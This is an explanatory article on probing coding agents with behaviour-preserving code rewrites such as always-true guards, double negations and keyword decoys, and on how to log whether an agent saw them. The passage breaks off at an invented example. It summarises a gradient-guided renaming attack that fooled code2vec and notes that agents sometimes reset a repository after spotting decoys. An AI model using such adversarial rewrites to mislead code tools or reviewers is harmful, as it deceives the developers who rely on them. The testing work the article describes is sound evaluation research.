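# Testing whether coding agents notice altered code: semantics-preserving transformations as probes

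## What the test is and where it came from

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository over many steps, using tools to search, read, edit and run code. When a developer gives it a bug report, it returns a change to the code, and running the project's tests shows whether the change works. How carefully the agent read the code is harder to determine. One method uses semantics-preserving transformations, which change the source code without changing the program's observable behaviour. The experimenter uses them to make parts of the code look strange, then gives the agent an ordinary bug to fix. Afterwards, the experimenter checks whether the agent fixed the bug and whether anything in the run suggests that it noticed the strange code.

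### The agent and its task

A language model on its own only produces text, so to act on a repository it needs a scaffold. This is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its context (the text it has in view at each step) and runs the agent's loop. Drăgoi's master's thesis from Delft, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (2026), describes that loop: the agent reads some code, takes an action such as editing a file or running a test, observes the result, and uses it to choose the next action. The trajectory is the full record of one run, with the model's messages, its tool calls and the tools' output. An experimenter can use it to check which lines of code the tools returned to the model.

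Many of the tasks come from SWE-bench or its descendants. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on a code change that the project accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that also changed the project's tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, but not the developers' solution (the reference patch) or the tests that came with it. The evaluation software then applies the agent's patch to the snapshot and runs the tests. At least one test per task fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch, and a median of 51 more check that existing features still work. A run counts as resolved if all of these tests pass, and the resolve rate is the share of runs that are resolved.

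The average issue is 195 words long. The average repository has about 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, and the average reference patch adds or removes 32.8 lines, roughly one for every 13,000 in the repository. In 2023, a retrieval program picked some files for the model, which then wrote a patch in one attempt. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Drăgoi credits SWE-agent, an early scaffold, with raising the share of issues resolved from 3.8% for non-interactive models to 12.5% by letting the model navigate, edit and run tests. Because such an agent chooses what it reads, two runs on the same task can read quite different code.

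### One function, three ways

Take a four-line Python function that computes a shipping fee. Members and large orders pay nothing, everyone else pays 5.

```python
def shipping_fee(total, member):
    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Here is the same function with an always-true guard, an `if` statement whose condition can never be false, around its body:

```python
def shipping_fee(total, member):
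    if 4 > 1 or member:
        if member or total >= 50:
            return 0
        return 5
```

And here it is with a double negation:

```python
def shipping_fee(total, member):
    if not not (member or total >= 50):
        return 0
    return 5
```

Because `4 > 1` is true, Python skips the rest of the condition and runs the original body. In the last version, the two `not`s cancel out because an `if` depends only on whether its condition counts as true. In a `return` statement they could cause a bug, since `not not "gold"` gives `True` and the caller may have wanted the string. All three functions return the same fee for the same order. The two rewrites are usable as probes because a human reviewer would probably notice either one and question it.

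Someone has to check that a rewrite preserves behaviour. Hort et al. (2025), in *Semantic-preserving transformations as mutation operators*, checked 39 published transformations by hand and found that 23 changed what the code meant. An agent would be right to object to any of those 23, and if it failed after one of them, the change in the program's behaviour might be the cause.

### Testing without a known answer

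The reasoning behind the test is older than language models. To test a program, you normally need an oracle, a way of knowing the correct output for a given input, but often there isn't one. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a 1998 report that went online much later, proposed working around this by constructing further test cases from one that appears to have succeeded.

For example, a tester may not know the shortest distance between two towns on a map with a million roads. But if every road runs both ways, a route planner must give the same distance from A to B as from B to A. If it gives 212 km one way and 219 km the other, it contains a fault, even though the tester cannot tell which number is wrong. This required relationship between the outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

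A model of code takes a program p as input. If T(p) is a rewrite of p that does the same thing, the model M should give the same answer to both, so the relation is M(T(p)) = M(p).

This equation is too strict for a coding agent, which can work twice on the same repository and produce two different correct patches, or succeed once and fail once. The relation therefore has to hold between probabilities, so that the agent is as likely to produce a patch that passes the tests on the rewrite as on the original. Checking this requires repeated runs.

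### From method names to whole repositories

Researchers began testing neural models of code this way around 2019. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, searched for the most damaging rewrites. One of their targets was code2vec, a network that predicts a Java method's name from its body. They used the network's gradients to find a new variable name that would push the prediction towards a wrong answer. For one sorting method, code2vec predicted `sort` with 98.5% probability. After they renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains`; when they instead added an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, it predicted `escape`. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the attack succeeded up to 94% of the time.

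Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, applied seven fixed rewrites, with no adversary, to about 2.1 million Java methods. They compared the models' predictions before and after, using the metamorphic relation as their explicit standard. On the smallest of their three datasets, renaming a variable changed the name code2vec predicted for 55% of the altered methods, and swapping two independent statements changed it for 72%. These changes often replaced one wrong name with another, because the models had misnamed most of the original methods.

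Models that write code can be measured more reliably, because their output can be run. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) collected over 30 rewrites that could plausibly occur in practice, including typos in the documentation, renamed functions, exchanged loops and dead code, and used unit tests to judge the generated programs. A model counted as robust on a prompt only if it solved every altered version of it. This standard is strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of solving each of five versions would solve all five only 59% of the time.

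Studies of this kind became more common, and *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviews 45 papers from 2019 to 2024. Drăgoi notes that robustness studies almost always gave a standalone model a single function-length snippet. Researchers began testing agents in whole repositories only recently. In a July 2026 thesis, Drăgoi tested two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 25 Java tasks with renamed identifiers, restructured control flow and reordered methods. For *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues changed the issue text, the names, the order of definitions and the code near the bug to separate comprehension from memory of well-known public repositories. Both studies aimed mainly to measure success and effort.

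### What an unchanged result can mean

A model given a short snippet always has the altered line in its input, but a coding agent working in a repository of 438,000 lines may never read that line. The agent also produces more kinds of output than code2vec, which could output only a method name. It writes messages, runs commands and edits files, and any of these may show that it found something strange.

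So the same planted guard can be used to test both robustness and detection. Comparing resolve rates shows whether the agent still succeeds (robustness), but someone has to read the trajectory to find out whether the agent registered the guard as unusual (detection). An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It may spot the guard, spend a dozen steps tidying it away and break something in the process, or it may fix the bug two functions further down without mentioning the guard.

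An agent can have the same resolve rate with and without the alterations whether or not it understood the code. It may never have seen the altered lines, because its searches led elsewhere. It may have seen them and passed over them. Or it may have read them as one would hope, working out that `4 > 1` is always true and concluding that the guard was harmless before carrying on.

The trajectory can rule out the possibility that the agent never saw the altered lines. If the tool outputs contain those lines, there was exposure, meaning that the scaffold showed them to the model. It is much harder to tell whether the agent overlooked the change or understood it without saying so. An agent that recognizes that a guard has no effect has little reason to mention it while fixing a bug, so silence after exposure is consistent with both.

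### The set-up of the main study

In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (August 2026), Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues measured robustness at scale and also examined some of the trajectories. They wrote 14 transformations, including the always-true guard and the double negation, and a program that picks three at random and applies them across a repository. This produces a variant, an altered copy of the repository that should behave identically to the original.

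The team ran two scaffolds, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode. In mini-SWE agent, the model has one tool, the command line, and a single context that only grows. OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and its main agent can pass parts of the job to subagents with their own contexts. This complicates detection, because a subagent may see an altered line while the main agent gets only the subagent's report. Each scaffold ran with the same four models. The team hosted Qwen 3.6-27B on its own server and used MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 through Amazon's cloud.

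Of the 54 tasks, 28 come from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-curated subset of SWE-bench, and 26 come from SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark of longer tasks. Mahmud and colleagues chose only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, on the public leaderboard for Verified and in their own trial runs for Pro. This leaves room for the resolve rate to fall, but it also means the results provide little evidence about tasks at the limit of what agents can do.

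Every pairing of scaffold and model worked on every task 40 times, 20 times on the original repository and 20 times on altered ones. That makes 2,160 runs per pairing and 17,280 in all. Each altered run got a fresh variant, so no variant came up twice. One might expect it to be better to run each variant several times and average out the agent's moods, but the arithmetic goes the other way. Let p be the agent's chance of resolving a given variant, σ² the variance of p from one variant to another, and ν the average of p(1 − p), which is the noise that remains when the agent faces the same variant again. With R runs in total and K runs on each variant, the variance of the estimated resolve rate is

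(Kσ² + ν) / R

which is smallest at K = 1. Put in some invented numbers, σ² = 0.02, ν = 0.10 and R = 20. Twenty variants with one run each give a standard error of about 7.7 percentage points; four variants with five runs each give 10. A run on a new variant samples both kinds of chance, and a repeat samples only the agent's.

Running each variant only once makes detection harder to measure, because an agent that didn't mention a particular guard might have mentioned it on another run.

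The evidence is also much stronger on resolve rates than on noticing. The resolve rates are based on all the runs, while Mahmud and colleagues' findings about noticing come from 20 trajectories that they analysed by hand. They picked 8 of these because the alterations seemed likely to have interfered, and most of the others for features such as a large drop in success or high variance. A sample chosen this way can show that a behaviour occurs, but it can't provide a detection rate.

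## The alterations and how they keep behaviour unchanged

Mahmud and colleagues count behaviour as unchanged only if, for every possible input, the original and altered programs return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same effects on the outside world, and either both finish or both run forever. The definition leaves out speed and memory use.

Nine of the team's 14 transformations rewrite existing code, and the other five insert code that has no effect. Each transformation consists of a pattern to look for, a rewrite, and the conditions under which the rewrite is safe. The conditions were the hard part to write because a repository, unlike a short function, doesn't have everything relevant in view. Someone may have reused the name of a built-in function, variables rarely have declared types, and some code inspects its own structure while it runs. A single variant can contain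 thousands of rewritten places, so even a rare unsafe case is likely to turn up. The team therefore skips any place where it can't establish from the code that the rewrite is safe.

### Rewrites of existing code

Several of the rewrites rearrange conditions. One swaps the two branches of an `if` and negates the condition:

```python
# before
if member and total >= 50:
    fee = 0
else:
    fee = 5

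# after
if not (member and total >= 50):
    fee = 5
else:
    fee = 0
```

Negating `member and total >= 50` requires parentheses around the whole condition, because Python parses `not member and total >= 50` as `(not member) and (total >= 50)`. For a non-member with an order of 10, that expression is false, but the correct negation is true. A related rewrite turns `if A and B` into an `if A` with an `if B` inside it. If the original has an `else`, the new version needs two copies of it, since either condition can fail.

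Another rewrite turns `total >= 50` into `50 <= total`. This kind of swap can change behaviour because Python evaluates operands from left to right. For example, `f.read(1) < f.read(1)` compares a file's next character with the one after it, and swapping the sides to get `f.read(1) > f.read(1)` reverses that comparison. Mahmud and colleagues describe conditions that exclude chained comparisons such as `0 < x < 10`, but they don't mention this case.

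Swapping the operands of `+`, `*` and the bitwise operators takes more care. `2 + 3` equals `3 + 2`, but `"ab" + "cd"` and `"cd" + "ab"` are different strings, and a class can define its own `+`. The tool uses Astroid, a library that infers types in Python code, and swaps the operands only if Astroid can infer a suitable type for both. It never swaps the operands of `and` and `or`. For example, `order and order.total` is safe when `order` is `None`, but `order.total and order` would crash.

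Loops change their appearance more. A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop that fetches each item itself:

```python
# before
for order in orders:
    ship(order)

# after
it_k3 = iter(orders)
while True:
    try:
        order = next(it_k3)
    except StopIteration:
        break
    ship(order)
```

Replacing a `for` loop with calls to `iter` and `next` only works if those names and `StopIteration` still have their usual meanings, so the tool skips the loop if the surrounding code has redefined any of them. It must also put brackets around the items in `for x in a, b`, because `iter(a, b)` creates an iterator that calls `a` repeatedly until it returns `b`.

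A `while` loop gets an extra copy of its body, followed by the original loop and a `break`:

```python
# before
while queue:
    handle(queue.pop())

# after
while queue:
    handle(queue.pop())
    while queue:
        handle(queue.pop())
    break
```

With five items in the queue, both versions check `queue` six times, which matters when the check has side effects. The tool skips loops with an `else` clause, because the added `break` would stop that clause from running.

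The renaming rule replaces a local variable's name with a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database, or with five random letters if it finds no suitable synonym. It skips parameters, loop variables, variables that hold the result of a call, and variables assigned more than once. This leaves mostly simple assignments such as `limit = 50`.

The last rule splits strings. For example, `"shipping fee"` becomes `"shipp" + "ing fee"`, so a search for the whole phrase misses it. The rule must skip strings with a method call attached, because after the split the call would apply only to the second piece. `"{}-{}".format(a, b)` fills both slots, but `"{}" + "-{}".format(a, b)` leaves the first one unfilled.

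### The double negation

The double negation turns `if c:` into `if not not (c):` and does the same for `while`. To choose a branch, Python evaluates `c` and converts the result to true or false. The inner `not` makes the same conversion once and flips the answer, and the outer `not` flips it back. If the conversion raises an error, as it does for a NumPy array with several elements, both versions raise the same error.

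The rule leaves `return` statements and assignments alone, since these may depend on the original value of `c`. Among `if` and `while` conditions, it skips those that are literally `True` or `False`, as in `while True:`, and those that are already negated as a whole, such as `not x`. It may still rewrite `not a and b`, where the `not` covers only part of the condition. Neither exclusion is necessary for correctness, since `not not (not x)` would choose the same branch as `not x`.

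The second exclusion makes the order of the rewrites matter when a variant combines several. If the branch swap comes first, the condition starts with `not`, so the double negation skips it. If the double negation comes first, the swap can produce `if not (not not (c))`.

The rewrite adds no lines, names or indentation, so almost the only code that could behave differently is code that reads its own source text or compiled form. It is one of the safest alterations in the catalogue and makes one of the smallest visible changes.

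### The always-true guard

The always-true guard goes around an existing block of 5 to 100 lines. The body of the shipping function shown earlier, at three lines, would be too short. A grammar generates the condition at random, and a depth setting controls how complicated it gets. Conditions of increasing depth might look like this (the examples are invented):

```python
if 4 > 1:
if 4 > 1 and not (3 == 8):
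if not (3 == 8 or not (4 > 1)) or 7 < 2:
```

Working out whether an arbitrary condition is always true can be very hard, so the generator starts from parts with known values and combines them only in ways that keep the result true. It can join two true parts with `and`, follow a true part with `or` and any expression, or negate a false part.

A condition meant to always be true is safest when its result depends only on constants. `x == x` is false when `x` is the floating-point value "not a number", and `x or not x` raises an error for the NumPy array mentioned above. The earlier example, `4 > 1 or member`, is safe because Python never evaluates `member`.

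The guard also works because an `if` in Python doesn't create a new scope, so later code can still use a variable that the wrapped block assigned. In Java or C, a variable declared inside the new braces would go out of scope at the closing brace, and the same wrapper could stop the program from compiling.

The tool skips any block that begins with a documentation string. Python treats a string as documentation only if it is the first statement of a function, class or module. If the guard enclosed the string, the function would lose its documentation, which some programs print as their help message.

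Even a correct guard moves the code below it down a line and indents everything inside it. The line numbers in error messages then change, so a program that recorded them would, strictly speaking, behave differently.

### Code that does nothing

A similar wrapper puts a block inside `try` and adds `except Exception: raise`, which catches an error and raises it again. This wrapper fails if the surrounding code has given the name `Exception` to something else. Python looks the name up only when an error occurs, so the altered program would work normally until then, when it would raise a confusing `TypeError`. The tool checks for this and skips such places.

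Dead code seems harmless because it never runs, but in Python it can still break a function:

```python
limit = 50

def free_shipping(total):
    if False:
        limit = 0
    return total >= limit
```

An assignment anywhere in a function makes the name local to the whole function, even if the assignment is unreachable. Here the last line raises an error because the local `limit` has no value. An inserted assignment therefore needs a name that the function doesn't already use.

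Two of the insertions are decoys, which contain a word from the task description so that they appear in the agent's searches. One decoy assigns the word to a variable that nothing reads. This is unsafe in a function that ends with `return send(**locals())`, because that call passes every local variable to `send`, including the new one, which `send` may not accept. The tool therefore skips functions that call `locals()`, examine their own stack frame, or run code from a string without specifying its variables.

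The other decoy adds a method to a class. The method's body is under `if False`, so calling it does nothing and returns `None`. Some classes behave differently depending on what they contain. For instance, an `Enum` turns its attributes into a fixed set of values. Mahmud and colleagues exclude `Enum` and several similar base classes, classes that intercept access to their own attributes, and classes that already declare a method with the decoy's name.

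Their list doesn't include inherited methods. If `GiftOrder` inherits a working `save` method from `Order`, a dead `save` added to `GiftOrder` would override it and silently save nothing. The decoys are named after methods mentioned in the bug report, so such a clash is plausible unless the software also checks parent classes.

### Testing the alterations

Mahmud and colleagues checked their rules with differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results. They applied one transformation at a time, everywhere it fitted in a project, and ran the project's full test suite before and after.

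| Project | What it does | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy | symbolic mathematics | 12,994 |
| sqlfluff | checks the style of SQL code | 10,060 |
| xarray | labelled multidimensional arrays | 19,917 |

The 14 transformations gave about 600,000 comparisons in total, and no test changed its outcome. Because the team applied one transformation at a time, it could have traced any change to the transformation that caused it.

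The result is reassuring, but the team says it doesn't prove equivalence. A test suite runs only part of the code, on some of the possible inputs, and checks only some of what happens. For example, tests that never trigger an error can't reveal a faulty error handler. The agents also worked on projects outside these three, including Ansible and the web browser qutebrowser, where different coding habits might break a rule.

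Each variant combines three transformations. Any sequence of rules is safe if each rule is safe on every program, but the tests covered each rule only on unaltered code, and the team did not rerun them on the finished variants. Running the task's existing tests on all 8,640 variants before the agents started would have caught many broken ones and cost far less than the agent runs.

No checker can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. For any program Q, we could write a program A that prints "done" and a program B that runs Q, hiding its output and errors, and then prints "done". A and B behave the same exactly when Q finishes, so a checker that worked for every pair could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

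Turing's result still allows proofs about particular rewrites, and the argument above for the double negation is close to one. But the result does mean that safety has to come from the design of each rule, with testing as a backup.

### What goes wrong in published tools

Hort et al. show how often that design fails. They found 28 publications with 94 different transformations. Nineteen of the publications shared their code, and four of these had several transformations that worked on C and C++. The hand check mentioned earlier covered 39 implementations from those four, and 23 failed, including every one from NatGen, one of the four projects.

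One failure involved moving a variable's declaration into a loop:

```c
/* before */
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) b[i] = 0;

/* after */
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) b[i] = 0;
```

After the change, `i` exists only inside the first loop, but the second loop still refers to it. Another tool renamed variables without accounting for the assembly code that some C functions contain.

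The team checked up to 20 altered functions per implementation and rejected the implementation if they found an error. The figure of 23 out of 39 (59%) is therefore the share of implementations rejected, not the share of rewrites that were wrong. An implementation that failed once counted the same as one that failed every time. Some of the implementations also came from projects with different kinds of input. But a clean result on 20 functions is weak evidence of safety, since an implementation that breaks one function in ten would still pass about 12% of the time.

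Faulty rewrites could have inflated the performance drops that robustness studies report, and nobody can say by how much without checking the altered programs. Hort et al. call for a shared library of transformations proven correct.

### A wider catalogue

The 14 transformations are a small selection of those possible. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) list 51 for Java and C in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, and used them to test programs that recognize when two pieces of code do the same job. Nine of these change names or constants, 20 change expressions and simple statements, and 22 change conditionals and loops.

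They also sort the operators by the kind of edit. Four only reorder existing code, such as two independent declarations. Twelve add or remove something redundant, such as turning `5` into `(5+0)` or back. The other 35 replace one form with another, such as `5` with `(7-2)`, `!(P && Q)` with `!P || !Q`, or an `if` with a `switch`.

The catalogue includes inserting an `if(false)` branch and replacing `true` with `!false`. These are its closest entries to an always-true guard around existing code and a double negation of a whole condition, neither of which it includes. It also leaves out changes to function and method interfaces.

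Changing a `for` loop into a `while` loop preserves behaviour only if the counter still updates after every iteration. In Java and C, a `for` loop updates its counter even when `continue` ends an iteration early. If the rewrite moves the update to the end of the `while` loop's body, `continue` skips it, and the loop may never end. The rewrite must either run the update before any `continue` that would skip it or leave the loop unchanged.

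Xu and colleagues tested the combination of all 51 operators by running original and altered programs on the same inputs. They found no differences across 1,165 programs and 5,282 inputs. They kept only inputs on which the original program ended normally, so the test provides little evidence about how the altered programs fail.

They compared different ways of making the same kind of change, such as two ways of turning an `if` into a `switch`, at the same places and with the same number of edits. Two versions could cause a similar overall loss in accuracy even though the programs made mistakes on different pairs of code. A result from a probe that uses one version may therefore not carry over to another. For example, an agent that notices `if 4 > 1` might miss a more elaborate guard.

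### Odd enough to notice, harmless enough to leave the task alone

Robustness researchers usually want rewrites that look natural, because failures on code that nobody would write matter little in practice. For *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked ten developers to judge about 1,100 rewrites of buggy Java programs, made with 18 transformations. The developers considered 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural. Every transformation produced some unnatural results, and changes to statements had the highest rate, at 62.4%.

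The size of a change is a poor predictor of how strange it looks. Renaming `val1` to `b5saeqw1` changes only one name, but any reader would notice it. To avoid this, Drăgoi had a language model propose plausible new names, about 900 per task. The agent had no reason to find these names odd, so they are suitable for testing robustness but not for testing whether the agent notices oddities.

A detection probe needs code that a careful reader would question. Mahmud and colleagues did not ask developers to rate their alterations, so the following ranking is a judgement based on how the code looks. It agrees with their remarks that some of the rewrites mimic routine refactoring and that double negation is easier to miss than some of the others.

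| How conspicuous | Alterations | Where similar code occurs naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Barely | swapped operands or comparisons, swapped branches, nested `if`s, synonyms for names | everywhere |
| Slightly | double negation, split strings, unused string variables | hasty edits, long lines, leftovers |
| Clearly | redundant `try`, `if False` blocks, dead methods, hand-written iterator loops, repeated loop bodies, random names | debugging remains, old or generated code |
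| Very | always-true guards, especially deep ones | almost nowhere except obfuscated code |

An agent that doesn't mention swapped operands has done nothing wrong, so we learn nothing from its silence. We learn more when an agent doesn't mention `if 4 > 1`, because few reviewers would let it through. The double negation is stranger than swapped operands but less strange than `if 4 > 1`, so it may help show how small an oddity an agent still mentions. Making the code as strange as possible would defeat the purpose, though, because when a variant contained too many decoys, agents often restored the original repository, which removed the probes.

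The alteration must also leave the repair task the same, and unchanged behaviour doesn't guarantee that. Splitting an `and` condition can duplicate the `else` branch, and unrolling a `while` loop duplicates its body. If the bug is in the duplicated code, the agent has to fix it in two places. This makes the repair harder, and an agent that fixes only one copy may fail for a reason unrelated to whether it noticed the alteration.

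A shallow guard comes closer to meeting both requirements. It stands out, a reader can dismiss it quickly, and the code inside changes only in its indentation. With a deeper guard, the agent has to work through the logic of the condition to be sure that the block always runs, so the guard starts to test reasoning as well as attention. The double negation disturbs the task even less than a shallow guard but is easier to overlook.

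A measured scale would be better than a ranking by eye. *Auto-SPT* (2025), which introduces a system for generating transformations automatically, criticizes existing hand-written ones partly because their strength is hard to judge. Le-Cong and colleagues tried one possible measure. They used a language model to calculate how predictable the code was, token by token, and compared the altered version with the original. Given one natural and one unnatural rewrite, this measure would rank them correctly about 70% of the time. That is too unreliable to judge a single guard, but it could help an experimenter sort a large set of alterations before testing agents on them.

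## Placing alterations where the agent will meet them

If a tester places one guard at random in a large repository, the agent will probably never see it. The tester can make an encounter likely by altering so much of the repository that the agent can hardly avoid the changes, by altering the files that the agent has to read, or by doing both, as Mahmud and colleagues do.

### How the sampler builds a variant

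Their sampler starts from the original repository, the text of the issue and a list of the files that the reference patch changes. For each of a task's 20 variants, it works as follows:

1. It copies the repository and picks three of the 14 transformations at random.
2. For each transformation, it draws a probability p between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability. It always includes the files that the reference patch changes and never includes test files.
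3. In each included file, it finds the candidate sites, which are the places where the transformation could apply, and rewrites a random 70% of them, rounded up.
4. If the transformation is a decoy, it first picks up to five keywords from the issue and then inserts each one, in a limited number of files.

Each transformation has a 3 in 14 chance of being selected, so about four of a task's 20 variants can contain always-true guards. Only 3% of variants combine guards with double negations. Researchers studying guards alone would do better to choose that transformation directly than to select transformations at random.

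Because p is drawn again for each variant, a variant can have a few local edits or changes nearly everywhere. In a repository with 400 source files, a fixed p of 0.5 would include about 200 files every time. When p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every number of files from 0 to 400 is equally likely.

If this draw treated all files alike, each transformation would have a 50% chance of missing a file that the agent has to repair, and all three would miss it one time in eight. The sampler therefore always includes the files in the reference patch. This doesn't guarantee that those files will be altered, since the loop-unrolling rule can't change a file without `while` loops. The sampler also doesn't target particular functions, so in a long file the altered lines may be far from the bug.

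An agent might also fix the bug in a different place from the project's developers. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents find relevant code, took 82 tasks that each had two different working patches and traced the code a developer would need for each patch. The two sets had an average overlap of 0.95, where 1 means identical. This is some evidence that the reference patch is a reasonable guide to where an agent needs to look, even if the agent writes a different fix.

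Test files stay unaltered because they determine whether a task counts as resolved. If the sampler rewrote them, a lower resolve rate could come from the changed tests rather than the agent's behavior.

The sampler leaves 30% of the candidate sites alone, so a file can contain both the ordinary and the rewritten form of the same pattern. Small files often contain only the rewritten form, because the sampler rounds up the number of sites to rewrite and so changes every site when there are three or fewer.

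For each task, Mahmud and colleagues averaged the share of source lines that the transformations targeted. The median of these averages was 6.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% on SWE-bench Pro. Both figures are lower bounds because they exclude the lines the transformations add. In a repository of 438,000 lines, 6.9% is about 30,000 lines.

### Decoys and their cap

The decoys must contain words that the agent is likely to search for. To choose these words, the sampler gives the issue to the same language model that drives the agent under test. The model picks out method names for the dead methods and literal strings for the unused assignments.

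Suppose that an issue complains about a banner with the text "free shipping". In this invented example, a search for the phrase finds one real line and three decoys:

```
shop/banner.py:88:     text = "free shipping"
shop/stock.py:31:      label_tmp = "free shipping"
shop/stock.py:47:      label_tmp = "free shipping"
shop/users.py:112:     label_tmp = "free shipping"
```

The agent has now seen three altered lines without opening a file.

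Mahmud and colleagues cap each decoy transformation at ten files, not counting the files in the reference patch. In their pseudocode, however, the count restarts for each keyword, so five keywords could lead to changes in 50 files. The 70% rule also applies inside each file, so a single file can contain many copies of the same decoy.

The team set the limits on keywords and files after seeing agents detect the changes and reset the repository. It did not tune the other settings, because testing a single alternative on one scaffold-model pair would have taken another 2,160 runs.

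The cap makes sense in a study of robustness but is a problem in a study of detection, because the team reduced the number of decoys until agents mostly treated the code as ordinary. Agents are therefore less likely to notice the remaining variants. A detection experiment could instead keep the runs with resets and vary the number of decoys, say from 5 files to 40, to find where agents begin to react.

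### How much code agents read, and when

The same *ContextBench* research measured how much code four models retrieved when they worked in mini-SWE agent. Multiplying the steps by the lines per step gives a rough total for each task:

| Model | Retrieval steps per task | Lines per step | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.87 | 119.29 | 700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.38 | 29.74 | 430 |
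| Devstral 2 | 22.16 | 11.98 | 265 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.57 | 26.29 | 200 |

Even 700 displayed lines would be under 0.2% of a repository with 438,000. But if 6.9% of the displayed lines were altered, the agent would see between 14 and 48 altered lines, including repeats. Most agents in the main study therefore probably saw some altered code. They may still have missed the most conspicuous alterations, and they could have seen none of the changes in a variant with few rewritten sites.

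Agents also often open few files. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the files that agents accessed in SWE-bench Verified tasks they had resolved. GPT-5 accessed only one file in 53.8% of these tasks and at most three in 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 accessed at most three in 55.7%. Across all tasks, resolved or not, the averages for eight models ranged from 1.69 files for GPT-4.1 to 17.32 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same placement would therefore give some models many more chances to meet an alteration than others.

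Alterations can also change how much the agent reads. Li and colleagues replaced direct imports with chains of intermediate files, moved constants into separate data files, and hid the file that needed repair among near-copies. The average number of files accessed rose from 4.77 to 13.24. These changes were designed to force wider reading, and adding a guard around one block should increase it much less. Still, a tester can't tell from a run on the original repository whether the agent will read the altered code in a variant.

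Agents keep reading code throughout a run. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?*, classified the commands that mini-SWE agent ran on SWE-bench Verified. Reading made up 40.1% of its actions and searching 31.0%, and the agent returned to both between edits and tests. When they gave the agent a package of likely relevant code at the start, reading fell to 19.2% and searching to 16.7%.

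Much of this reading is repeated. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), which compares agents trained on different sets of trajectories, 44% to 48% of file reads returned to a file the agent had already read. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests models working with a code editor's tools, agents went back to reading after 55.9% of their edits and directly to the command line after only 8.0%. An agent may therefore have several chances to notice an alteration near the line that needs repair. The function that contains the bug is a good place for a probe, as long as the probe doesn't make the repair harder.

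### Exposure means displayed lines

An agent can open a file without seeing the alteration, since it may ask for only lines 200 to 260 of a 900-line file. A search can also show the agent a line from a file it never opens.

To log exposure, a tester needs to record every altered line when building the variant and save the exact text that the model receives from each tool call. If an output shows lines a to b of a file and an alteration occupies lines c to d, the two overlap when a ≤ d and c ≤ b. The software behind *ContextBench* records the path, line range and content of each piece of code that an agent inspects, then measures the overlap with code that human experts marked as necessary. It could log exposure if the altered lines replaced the experts' lines.

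An always-true guard may enclose 100 lines of ordinary code, but only the line with the condition reveals the alteration. An agent that reads only lines from the middle sees extra indentation but nothing strange. The log should therefore mark the lines that reveal each alteration, rather than every line the alteration changed.

Line numbers can shift when the agent edits a file. If it adds six lines at the top, a guard on line 160 moves to line 166. The tester can track these shifts or search the outputs for the altered text. *Knowledge as Code* (2026), a study of where the content of agents' edits comes from, uses a text search to record whether each distinctive token first appeared in the output of a read, in the output of a program run, or elsewhere. Numbers count as distinctive only if they have at least three digits, so this search would miss `if 4 > 1`. A guard such as `if 4817 > 212`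 would be much easier to trace. Swapping operands adds no distinctive token, and the resulting text, such as `50 <= total`, might already appear elsewhere in the original code, so the tester also needs the file and line number to identify the alteration.

The log also has to cover every way code reaches the model. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of why coding agents succeed or fail, uses fixed rules to separate whole-file views, reads of selected lines, and searches. This is a useful start, but you can't tell what the model saw from a command's name alone. `grep -n` prints the matching lines, while `grep -l` prints only file names. Liang and colleagues class `grep` with commands that return listings rather than code, which works for counting actions but would miss the decoys in the search above. The model can also see source lines in a failed test's error message or in the output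 of `git diff`, which normally shows three unchanged lines on either side of each edit.

Counting only calls to the file-reading tool can miss altered code that the agent sees through other tools. *How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, with and without searchable maps of the repository. Without a map, the agent made an average of 12.7 calls to its file-reading tool and 25.2 to the command line on SWE-bench Pro. With a map, the file-reading calls fell to between 7.6 and 8.7. On a separate task of finding faulty files in Linux, they fell from 8.4 to about 1 or less. These lower counts leave out the code the agent saw through the maps, which also return pieces of source code.

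Scaffolds may also shorten long outputs before passing them to the model. The log must record the shortened version, since the model never receives the rest. In OpenCode, the log should also record whether the main agent or a subagent received the text.

Asking the agent at the end which code it used is an unreliable way to learn what it inspected. *ContextBench* had agents list the code they considered essential before submitting a patch, and warns that this list may differ from what they had inspected. It also found that all four models lost relevant code between inspection and the final patch, with GPT-5 losing the least and Devstral 2 the most.

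Mahmud and colleagues recorded which files both the agent and the transformations had touched, and used this record to help people analyse trajectories. They do not report how many of the 8,640 altered runs showed the agent the altered lines, so we cannot tell how many of the silent runs were missed opportunities to notice an alteration.

### An invented example

Suppose that a variant has 40 altered sites. The agent opens three files, which contain 12 of them:

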